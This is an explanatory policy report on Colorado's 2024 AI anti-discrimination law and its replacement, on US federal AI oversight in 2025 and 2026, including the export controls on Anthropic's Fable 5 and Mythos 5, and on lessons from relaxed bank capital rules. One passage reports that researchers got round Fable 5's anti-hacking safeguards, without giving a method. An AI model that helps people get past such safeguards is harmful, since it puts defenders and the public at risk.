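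Suppose a retailer with 200 employees uses software to rank applicants, and the software gives low scores to people from certain neighbourhoods, which mostly excludes one ethnic group. The 2024 law would have required the retailer to check for this problem every year, report any discrimination to the Attorney General within 90 days of discovering it, and give rejected applicants the main reasons and a chance to appeal.

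### The governor's reservations and the special session

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 17 May 2024 "with reservations". In his signing letter, quoted in The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*, he warned of a "complex compliance regime" and argued that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation and competition. He wanted federal rules to ensure "a level playing field across states", according to Denver7's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs AI bill, several others into law*.

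The bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, had worked with a Connecticut senator on identical bills, but Connecticut's governor threatened a veto shortly before Colorado's final votes, which left Colorado more isolated than Rodriguez had planned. The Colorado Attorney General's office had the opposite worry from Polis and told legislators that the bill contained too few safeguards.

Within a month, Polis, Rodriguez and the Attorney General had promised to revise the law. An attempt to amend it failed in spring 2025, and Polis asked the legislature to postpone the law until January 2027. That August, he called a special session because federal tax changes had left the state with a projected deficit of $783 million. The call, printed in the Colorado Senate's *Senate Journal* (2025), also put the AI law on the agenda. The call limited legislators to "adjustments and reductions" in the law's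 costs and practical burdens, so the session was set up to relax the law.

Legislators introduced four bills. Two would have repealed all or nearly all of the law, and a third would have limited it to employment and public safety. Rodriguez proposed replacing it with a law based on disclosure. Simon recounts in *Colorado's AI Act* that leading Democrats thought they had a deal, but it collapsed over joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover full damages from either the developer or the deployer. Technology companies objected, and Rodriguez withdrew the provision too late to save the agreement. Legislators then changed only the starting date, from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

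The legislature replaced the law less than nine months after Simon, who supports it, took its survival as proof of resilience and thought the new deadline made wholesale changes practically impossible.

### What the cost estimates covered

In his call, Polis put the cost to state agencies at nearly $5 million a year. The figure stunned Representative Brianna Titone, another sponsor, who said in Denver7's *Colorado's AI regulations will be under the microscope during special legislative session* that the legislature's nonpartisan staff had found no need for extra money in 2024. Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect* reports two other administration figures: $2.5–5 million from the budget director and up to $6 million from Polis.

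The estimates differed largely because it was unclear which computer systems the law covered. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024) assumed that it covered few existing state systems. The Judicial Department assumed that it covered any work done by a computer instead of a person, and asked for more than seven positions, mostly in probation. The legislature funded only half a position, for a system that assigns risk scores to people on probation. A year later, the final version of Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025) reported that agencies still disagreed about what the law covered. By then, suppliers had added generative AI to much of the agencies' ordinary software.

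The highest cost estimates were for Rodriguez's proposed rewrite, not the 2024 law. The first version of the same note, also titled Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025), estimated that the rewrite would cost $7.1 million a year for just two departments. The rewrite would have covered a broader range of software and required agencies to give each affected person a list of 20 personal characteristics behind the decision. After amendments and new information from departments, JBC Staff (2025), who work for the legislature's budget committee, estimated almost the same cost for four departments. The law that finally passed was far cheaper for the state, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff (2026).

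| Who produced the figure | Cost to the state | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative Council Staff, 2024 | No extra funding | The 2024 law, read narrowly |
| Judicial Department, 2024 | About $0.65–0.67 million a year | The 2024 law, read broadly, in that department |
| Governor's call, August 2025 | Nearly $5 million a year | The 2024 law, all state agencies |
| Legislative Council Staff, August 2025 | At least $4.4 million, then $7.1 million a year | The proposed rewrite, two departments |
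| JBC Staff, August 2025 | $4.8 million, then $7.1 million | The amended rewrite, four departments |
| Legislative Council Staff, May 2026 | $56,286 in the first year, then nothing | The replacement law |

Even $5 million was only about 0.6% of the projected deficit, so changing the AI law could do little to close it. None of these figures included what private companies would spend or how much discrimination the law might prevent. In his call, Polis mentioned "high costs" for businesses but did not estimate them.

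### What the replacement changed

After the special session, Polis set up a working group that included legislators, the Attorney General's office and the technology industry. The group helped write the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), known as SB 189, which Polis signed on 14 May 2026. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, the month Polis had originally asked for. It covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision.

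| Subject | 2024 law | SB 189 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No separate duty; existing anti-discrimination law applies |
| Risk management programme | Required of deployers | Removed |
| Impact assessment | At least once a year, and after substantial changes | Removed |
| Reporting discrimination to the Attorney General | Within 90 days of discovery | Removed |
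| Developers' information for deployers | Uses, data, limits, and tests for discrimination | Uses, data, known limits, and instructions for monitoring and human review |
| Notice before a decision | Directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Main reasons, the AI's contribution and the data used | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the technology's role; data details on request |
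| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney General; a defence for companies that find and fix violations and follow a recognised framework | Attorney General; usually 60 days to fix a violation, until 2030 |

Under SB 189, the retailer would have to tell applicants about its ranking software and explain a rejection, but it would not have to check whether the software excludes an ethnic group. A rejected applicant could correct personal data or ask for a review, but one person's file rarely shows that a system disadvantages a whole group, so such discrimination could easily continue unnoticed.

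SB 189 is stricter in a few respects. Human reviewers must be trained, must have the authority to overturn the decision, and must not simply defer to the software. Developers and deployers generally cannot use a contract to pass on liability for their own discrimination. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* argues that the new law may also cover more organisations, partly because it drops some exemptions for federally regulated businesses. SB 189 also drops the exemption for deployers with fewer than 50 employees, but this matters little because the exemption mostly covered duties that no longer exist.

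### Cost, lobbying, the federal order and the lawsuit

Polis raised concerns about compliance costs when he signed the law, 19 months before the federal executive order against state AI laws and almost two years before the lawsuit. The concern was partly about competition, since companies elsewhere would not face the same duties. Duball, in *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*, quotes one of the working group's aims as "ensuring that Colorado is not left on an island".

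Simon cites an Axios Denver analysis that found more than 100 companies and organisations had hired about 150 lobbyists to influence Rodriguez's bill in the special session. Rodriguez said that businesses, consumer advocates, unions and educators had come together on the bill, and blamed large technology companies for its failure. The lobbyists did not win a repeal that summer, but the delay gave them another legislative session to seek changes.

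President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to identify burdensome state AI laws, challenge them and penalise the states that had passed them. The Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement* (2026) calls the order perhaps the most important catalyst for the replacement. The order came too late to explain the August delay, but the administration had threatened that summer to withhold AI funding from states with burdensome rules. Titone said then that federal opposition, not a lack of time, was the real obstacle. The order may help explain why legislators removed duties in 2026 that they had only postponed in 2025.

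xAI's lawsuit added pressure in the final weeks. On 9 April 2026, the company asked a federal court to block the 2024 law, arguing that it was too vague, forced companies to speak, regulated businesses outside Colorado and treated people unequally. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law. The department focused on provisions under which a company's use of AI to widen its applicant pool did not count as discrimination if the aim was to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

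Three days later, a judge granted a joint request to suspend enforcement, without ruling on whether the law was constitutional. In mid-May the legislature passed SB 189, which left out the diversity provision. The lawsuit probably made legislators hurry, but they had been trying to rewrite the law since the previous year.

The suspension also covers SB 189, and LawFuel reports that it will last until 14 days after the court rules on a request xAI has not yet made. The Attorney General has promised not to enforce either law before finishing the rules that implement SB 189. This matters for the 2024 law because SB 189 does not formally repeal it until January 2027, six months after its duties were due to begin. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) still concluded that the 2024 law would never take effect.

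### Whether the first law was unworkable

The best evidence that the first law was unworkable comes from state agencies. If the courts and the legislature's analysts could not agree on what it covered, a small company whose office software had just gained AI features would have struggled too. The Attorney General could have clarified the definitions but had proposed no rules when the law was delayed. Rodriguez later called the law "pretty aggressive" and told CBS News, "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

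Other complaints were weaker. The law required only high-level summaries of training data and did not require anyone to disclose a trade secret. Developers still feared having to reveal valuable information about their data, according to Samuel Jay, who directs digital learning at Metropolitan State University of Denver.

Unclear definitions were a reason to rewrite them, and perhaps to delay the law in the meantime, but they do not explain why legislators removed the duty of care and the impact assessments altogether. SB 189 also leaves the meaning of "materially influence" unsettled. David Stauss, a lawyer quoted by Duball, expects the Attorney General's rules on that term to determine how much the new law covers.

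More than 50 civil society groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and AARP Colorado, had supported Rodriguez's rewrite in August 2025 but opposed further delay. They argued that delay would leave people unprotected and reward "intransigence" in the negotiations, according to Government Technology's *Colorado Passes Bill Amending Current AI Legislation*.

They turned out to be largely right. Their preferred rewrite would have required developers to analyse the risk that a system would break anti-discrimination law and to disclose what they had done about it. SB 189 does not require that analysis. It also divides liability according to fault and creates no new joint and several liability, so companies avoided the provision that had ended the August deal. Still, the new law passed by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. Rodriguez said "I am not happy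 with that" about the bill's narrower scope, but led it through the legislature anyway.

### Evidence that Colorado could have gathered

When Polis signed the 2024 law, he wanted any later changes to follow evidence-based recommendations. But nobody could measure how much discrimination the impact assessments would uncover, or what they would cost an ordinary company, because the duties never took effect. The agencies' disagreement was evidence that the law was unclear, and it supported part of the revision. Legislators had no comparable evidence that decision-making software had become less likely to discriminate, or that assessments would fail to detect discrimination.

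The state could have learned more without enforcing the whole law. It could have run a trial assessment of its probation software and recorded the hours spent and the problems found. Companies could have volunteered their recruitment tools for similar trials. Legislators could have started with employment and public safety, as one of the August bills proposed, and used the results to decide whether to apply the duties elsewhere.

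Starting in January 2028, SB 189 requires the Attorney General to report each year how many enforcement actions the office has brought and how often it has given companies time to fix violations. Those reports will show whether the state enforces the rules on notices and explanations, but the law does not require anyone to measure whether the software it covers discriminates.

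## United States federal policy: rules withdrawn in 2025, checks added in 2026

President Donald Trump withdrew the main federal reporting rules for advanced AI in January 2025, and his administration argued that regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China. In June 2026 the administration asked developers for early access to their most capable models, forced Anthropic to take two models offline, and had OpenAI limit the launch of one of its own. Officials had new evidence that AI models could break into computer systems. That evidence explains most of the June executive order but much less of the action against Anthropic.

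### The 2023 reporting duties and their withdrawal

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government what they were training, how they protected the model's weights, and how the model had performed in tests for dangerous abilities. They could still release a model if its test results were alarming. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their clusters.

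Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He revoked dozens of Biden's other measures at the same time, without discussing what the AI reports had shown. A few days later, he told agencies to change policies that might inhibit AI development.

The fullest explanation came that July in the White House's AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race". Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* quotes its opening claim that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan called for cutting "red tape" and removing references to climate change, misinformation and diversity from federal safety frameworks. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later applied the same reasoning to military AI, arguing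 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The administration relaxed the rules mainly for economic reasons and partly for military ones. It objected that rules put the country at a disadvantage to a rival, and cited no finding that models had become safer or that the reports were useless. It also did not show that the reports slowed anyone down. The reporting requirement applied only to the largest training runs, whose developers could easily afford the paperwork.

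The Commerce Department kept a voluntary agreement to test Anthropic's models before release, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

### Mythos and the June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but gave access to 12 large technology and financial companies, and then to about 40 more, so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

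The Treasury reacted within days. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell had called in the heads of Wall Street banks to make sure they were preparing for attacks. Mueller's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (2026) reported warnings from financial institutions that advanced models could leave the Federal Reserve's payment systems vulnerable.

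Officials then argued for weeks about how strictly to vet new AI models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described a plan for a formal government role in vetting all new models, though some officials wanted only early access, with no power to block a release. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quoted Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser, who wanted models released after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". An early draft would have made the review mandatory. A later one would have given the government 90 days with each model, but Trump abandoned it in May.

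Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works in three steps:

- The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
- A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
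- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The public could therefore wait longer than 30 days. The order also rules out using this process to create a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement.

There are strong reasons to think evidence drove this tightening. Mythos was newer than the policy it changed, the danger was specific, and the order addressed little else. The officials involved had opposed new rules for more than a year, so they had no obvious motive to look for a reason to add any. Concern about cost affected how strict the order became. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* calls the cut from 90 days to 30 a compromise between officials focused on national security and those opposed to regulation.

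The order did not restore the rules Trump had revoked. The Congressional Research Service sees a continued shift away from AI safety concerns, such as whether a model follows human values, and towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify for review.

| Federal measure | What it asks of developers | Binding | What triggers it |
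|---|---|---|---|
| Order of October 2023 | Report training plans, protection of weights and test results | Yes, until January 2025 | Computing power used in training |
| Order of June 2026 | Offer early access to the model | No | Hacking ability on a classified benchmark |
| Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Obtain a licence before any foreign national uses Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Yes, for 18 days | Officials' judgment of those two models |
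| Request to OpenAI, June 2026 | Release GPT-5.6 to a small group first | No | A preview of the model for the government |

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, one week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards against hacking, went to the public. Anthropic had tested those safeguards with the government before the launch.

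Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around some of the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and then told Bessent. The next day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone that evening.

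In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials also believed that Amazon's discovery proved there was a security threat. A senior official told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls reluctantly, after "begging them for hours" to cooperate, as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw. A source familiar with Anthropic said a 90-minute deadline came without warning.

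The published evidence for this step is weak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same software flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. The government left those other models on the market, so if the ability itself was the danger, removing Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from attackers.

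Officials may have had better evidence that they did not publish. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export controls, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risks. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter. He said such assessments happen at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

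Suspicion about China may have mattered more than the flaw Amazon found. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos, although Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their talks. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to the earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's warning gave officials an opportunity to impose controls they were already considering.

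Another possible motive is a grudge. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had labelled it a supply chain risk. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the order. The limits on OpenAI's model two weeks later suggest that officials were worried about more than one company, but they asked OpenAI to restrict its model, whereas they had ordered Anthropic to do so. None of these motives was economic in the ordinary sense, since the order hurt a leading American company during a race that the administration wanted to win.

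The controls ended on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often. The company had also agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. The filter addressed the flaw officials had complained about, but it is less clear whether this safeguard justified 18 days without the model for all of its users, including those using it to defend computer systems.

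### Licensing in practice

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called this a short-term step and objected to making it "the long-term default". OpenAI judged that the model did not reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks in the company's Preparedness Framework. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

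Later that month, a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), described officials deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice developers had previously made. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions* on the legal website Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner had made the argument in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step amounts to licensing, but together the steps let the president decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank whose politics differ from the Center's, reached much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

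For Anthropic's two models, the description was literally true, because Lutnick's letter required a licence. For other developers, its accuracy depends on what happens to a company that declines to take part. The process is voluntary only in form, because the government backs it with a threat. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the route in the June order.

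The threat may not be lawful. Export rules cover the transfer of technology, and people who use Fable 5 reach it over the internet without receiving a copy. A Biden administration rule would have put model weights on the export control list, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025, according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". A company that sued might well win, but its model could be offline throughout the case, which would usually hurt it much more than a 30-day review.

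Unlike an ordinary licensing system, this one has no published criteria or route of appeal, which makes it easier to abuse. Conner imagines a president approving one company's model while holding back a rival's, perhaps because his family has invested in the first. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether new evidence justifies a restriction. The Atlantic Council article proposes that before suspending a widely used model, the government should have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

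### The president's statements and the unpublished framework

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) reports details that three people gave to Axios. The framework covers closed models and exempts open ones, which anyone can download. Officials test each model in a secure environment, and the developer's own employees face limits on using it during the 30-day review. The exemption leaves a large gap because a developer cannot recall an open model once people have copied it.

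In September the president seemed to reject the reasoning behind his own order. Amodei had called on 12 September for developers to slow down together and accept outside scrutiny, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had supported the idea. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and argued that "whoever wins AI, wins". Trump wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". Sacks responded to the call for a slowdown by saying that a company worried about its unreleased models could slow down without anyone's permission.

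Trump's tone then softened. On 4 October he announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, October 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, November 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

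These statements are a poor guide to what the government does. Officials restricted models in June even though the president opposed regulation, and no published rule followed the friendlier statements in November. That month the administration still refused to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Members of Congress have introduced bills that would require independent audits, security testing or reports of serious incidents. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests a smaller step, which is to keep the tests classified but publish a threshold so that developers know whether the government will review their model.

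### The argument over the race with China

The administration cited competition with China as the reason for withdrawing rules in 2025 and as an argument for overriding state AI laws in March 2026. It cited the same competition as a reason to restrict Anthropic's models in June and as a reason not to slow down in September. Because this pressure stayed the same, it cannot by itself explain why policy loosened and then tightened.

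A government competing with a rival country wants its companies to build better models sooner, but it also wants to keep the rival from using them, and these aims can conflict. As long as officials saw AI mainly as a commercial technology, safety rules looked like nothing but a burden. But a model that can find thousands of flaws in widely used software is also a weapon, and a country that releases it freely arms its rivals too. Mythos made it more urgent to keep such models from rivals, but building better models quickly mattered no less than before. Critics of the June measures could therefore appeal to the same rivalry, and RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and hand Chinese companies a victory.

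*The AI Race Isn't Real* disputes the idea of a race that must be won at all costs, both as a description of the competition and as a guide to policy. Figures in Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, partly support the first objection. The United States has 74% of the world's computing power for AI, and its best models still lead on the most complex tasks. But Chinese models can handle about 75% of the engineering tasks that one measurement company tracks, at around a fifth of the cost, and Chinese open models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in 2025. No single measure determines who has won, and a country can lead by one while trailing by another. As for policy, being first does not protect a country from a model that its own developers cannot control.

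One reply is that a lead can matter a great deal even if "race" is a bad word for the contest. Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, has warned that a country behind in AI would fall behind economically, militarily and scientifically. Amodei, who wants development to slow, accepts part of this argument. He thinks democratic countries can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed any further. He would widen the lead by restricting sales of advanced chips to China and protecting model weights from theft. Amodei would use the time a lead provides for safety work, whereas Trump treats a lead as a reason not to spend time on that work.

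The disagreement is about how large the lead is and how much of it a rule uses up. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and each new model waits 30 days for a government review. If the developer can use the model internally during the review, its research continues, and the lead in released models shrinks to about five months and stays there. If its staff cannot use the model to help build the next one, each review could set research back by up to a month, and six reviews might eliminate the lead. The reported limits on employees therefore affect the race more than the delay in public release does. The 2023 reporting duties delayed neither research nor release, so keeping the lead was never a strong reason to withdraw them.

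## Bank capital rules: what followed when standards were relaxed

The relaxations of AI standards are too recent for anyone to know what harm, if any, they will cause. Bank regulators have been lowering and restoring requirements for much longer, often under similar pressure, and in several cases the results are known. In the early 1980s US regulators let failing savings institutions operate with less capital, and the clean-up cost about $160 billion. In 2018 and 2019 Congress and the Federal Reserve eased the rules for mid-sized banks. One of those banks collapsed in 2023, though experts still disagree about how much the easing contributed. Another relaxation, during the pandemic, ended on schedule and did no visible damage.

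### How capital absorbs losses

A bank's capital is the value of its assets minus what it owes to depositors and other lenders. Losses reduce capital first, so depositors are safe until the capital runs out. The table shows two banks that each lose $6 million on bad loans.

| | Bank with 8% capital | Bank with 4% capital |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and other assets | $100 million | $100 million |
| Deposits | $92 million | $96 million |
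| Capital | $8 million | $4 million |
| Assets after the loss | $94 million | $94 million |
| Capital after the loss | $2 million | Minus $2 million |
| Who pays | The owners | The owners pay $4 million; depositors, their insurer or taxpayers pay $2 million |

Bank owners usually prefer to hold less capital. If two banks each earn $1 million in a good year, the owners of a bank with $8 million in capital make 12.5% on it, while the owners of a bank with $4 million make 25%. Owners keep all of the profit in good years, but others cover part of the loss in bad ones. Governments therefore set a minimum amount of capital, and banks always have a reason to ask for a lower one.

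### Savings and loan associations in the 1980s

American savings and loan associations (S&Ls) took deposits from savers and lent the money to home buyers, mostly through fixed-rate mortgages lasting decades. When interest rates soared around 1980, S&Ls had to pay savers more than their old mortgages earned. *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), records that S&Ls lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. Their capital, excluding intangible assets, fell from 5.3% of assets to 0.5% in two years.

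The industry's regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, responded by lowering the capital requirement from 5% of an S&L's insured deposits to 4% in November 1980 and 3% in January 1982. New S&Ls had 20 years to build up to the full amount. In the first year they needed only a twentieth of 3%, or 0.15%, so an investor with $2 million could start an S&L and expand it to about $1.3 billion in assets within a year.

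The board also changed how S&Ls calculated their capital. Suppose a healthy S&L took over a failed one that had $100,000 in deposits and a mortgage now worth $80,000. The healthy S&L could record the $20,000 difference as an asset called goodwill. From 1982, it could write off the goodwill over as long as 40 years, or $500 a year, while counting the mortgage's recovery to full value as income over about ten years, or $2,000 a year. For the first decade, the merger would add $1,500 a year to reported profits even if the business hadn't improved. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up two-thirds of the industry's official capital. The change also weakened enforcement, because the board could act against an S&L only on the basis of the official figures.

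Officials waited partly because many of them believed that the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. They also lacked the money to close the insolvent S&Ls. A national commission later estimated that doing so in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, roughly four times what the S&Ls' deposit insurance fund held. The Reagan administration opposed spending public money on the problem and did not want to alarm people by closing hundreds of institutions. The board lowered the requirement because the industry could not meet it, and nobody had found that S&Ls needed less protection against losses.

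The hope of recovery had some basis, since interest rates dropped sharply in 1983 and many traditional S&Ls became profitable again. But S&Ls with negative capital (again leaving out intangible assets) still held 35% of the industry's assets, and the board let them grow. The owner of an insolvent S&L has little to lose by making risky loans, because the owner may recover everything if they succeed and the insurer pays if they fail. Congress had just made such gambles easier by letting S&Ls lend property developers the full appraised value of a project and by raising the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. The industry's assets grew by 56% in three years, with much of the growth in commercial property, and then property prices collapsed in several regions.

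The final cost of the S&L crisis was just over $160 billion, of which federal taxpayers paid $132 billion. The lower capital requirement was only one of the causes. The board had too few examiners, paid them badly and gave them little power. The new lending rules and the property crash also did great damage. But lower capital standards let insolvent S&Ls stay open and make loans under the new rules. The FDIC's historians concluded that the government could have avoided much of the cost by protecting depositors in the early 1980s.

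The FDIC spent much less handling a similar problem at the mutual savings banks it insured, which had also made long-term loans at fixed rates and were losing money for the same reason. It also gave some of them temporary relief from capital rules, but it restricted their growth and had the money to close the worst. Some of these banks later failed, at a small fraction of what the S&L failures cost. Relief from a standard was much less dangerous when the regulator limited what weak institutions could do with it.

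The relaxation also spread. Many of California's largest S&Ls switched from state to federal regulation, so the state lost influence and fees. California then passed a law that let state-regulated S&Ls invest in property without limit. Texas and Florida had similarly liberal laws, and the FDIC history calls the states' behaviour "competition in laxity". S&Ls also put pressure on ordinary banks by outbidding them for deposits and offering developers easier terms, so some banks copied the S&Ls' lending practices. Hugh McColl, who ran the bank NCNB, complained that a neighbour's poor lending policy could "crush even your wisest decision" by flooding the market with buildings.

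The board began to tighten its rules in late 1984, despite bitter opposition from the industry, the administration and important members of Congress. It limited growth at weak S&Ls, and the industry's growth rate fell from nearly 20% in 1984 to less than 10% in 1985, but losses on existing loans kept growing. In 1989 Congress abolished the board and began to phase out the special treatment of goodwill. A 1991 law requires regulators to take increasingly severe action as a bank's capital falls below set levels. This requirement resembles the if-then commitments in AI safety frameworks, except that a government agency decides whether the bank has crossed a threshold.

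### Mid-sized banks and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required stricter standards for every bank with at least $50 billion in assets. Mid-sized banks argued that the rules suited giant banks but cost smaller ones too much. Greg Becker, chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), asked the Senate in 2015 to raise the threshold, saying that banks like his did not threaten the financial system.

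Congress raised the asset threshold for stricter standards to $250 billion in 2018, though it let the Federal Reserve (the Fed) apply them to banks above $100 billion. In 2019 the Fed divided large banks into four categories with different requirements, which it said would match the rules more closely to each bank's risks. The motive for the change was mainly economic, since its supporters objected to the cost of the rules for banks they already considered safe.

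SVB then tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Its customers were mostly technology companies and their investors, who kept far more in their accounts than deposit insurance covered. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after. Together, these withdrawals would have been about 85% of the bank's deposits. California's bank regulator closed SVB before that could happen.

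SVB had $212 billion in assets, and its failure was the second most costly in US history (Campbell, 2026, *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*). Signature Bank failed two days later. Gulf News reported that, to stop the panic from spreading, regulators guaranteed every deposit at both banks, including those above the insurance limit, and the Fed opened an emergency lending programme. The main argument for easing the rules by exempting banks of this size was that they posed little danger to the wider system. The government's response undermines that argument, because it treated SVB's failure as a systemic threat.

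Federal Reserve staff who had not supervised SVB reviewed its failure. The *Executive Summary* of their review, published in April 2023, blames the bank's managers first. It also criticises supervisors for not appreciating how vulnerable the bank was and for being slow to make it fix the problems they found. It says that the changes of 2018 and 2019 weakened both the rules and the way supervisors applied them. The reviewers used the bank's reports to the Fed to calculate how SVB would have done under the old requirements.

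| Requirement | What applied to SVB in March 2023 | The old rule | SVB's result under the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough liquid assets to survive a 30-day crisis | No standard ratio yet; a reduced version was due late in 2023 | At least 100% | Failed: 91% in December 2022, 83% in February 2023 |
| Enough stable funding for a year | No requirement yet | At least 100% | Passed |
| Capital in relation to risk | Could ignore losses on bonds available for sale | Had to count those losses | 10.4% instead of 12.1%, still above the basic minimum |
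| Capital in relation to all assets and commitments | Only a simpler ratio | An additional minimum of 3% | Passed |
| Fed stress test | First one due in 2024 | Every year from 2020 | Unknown |

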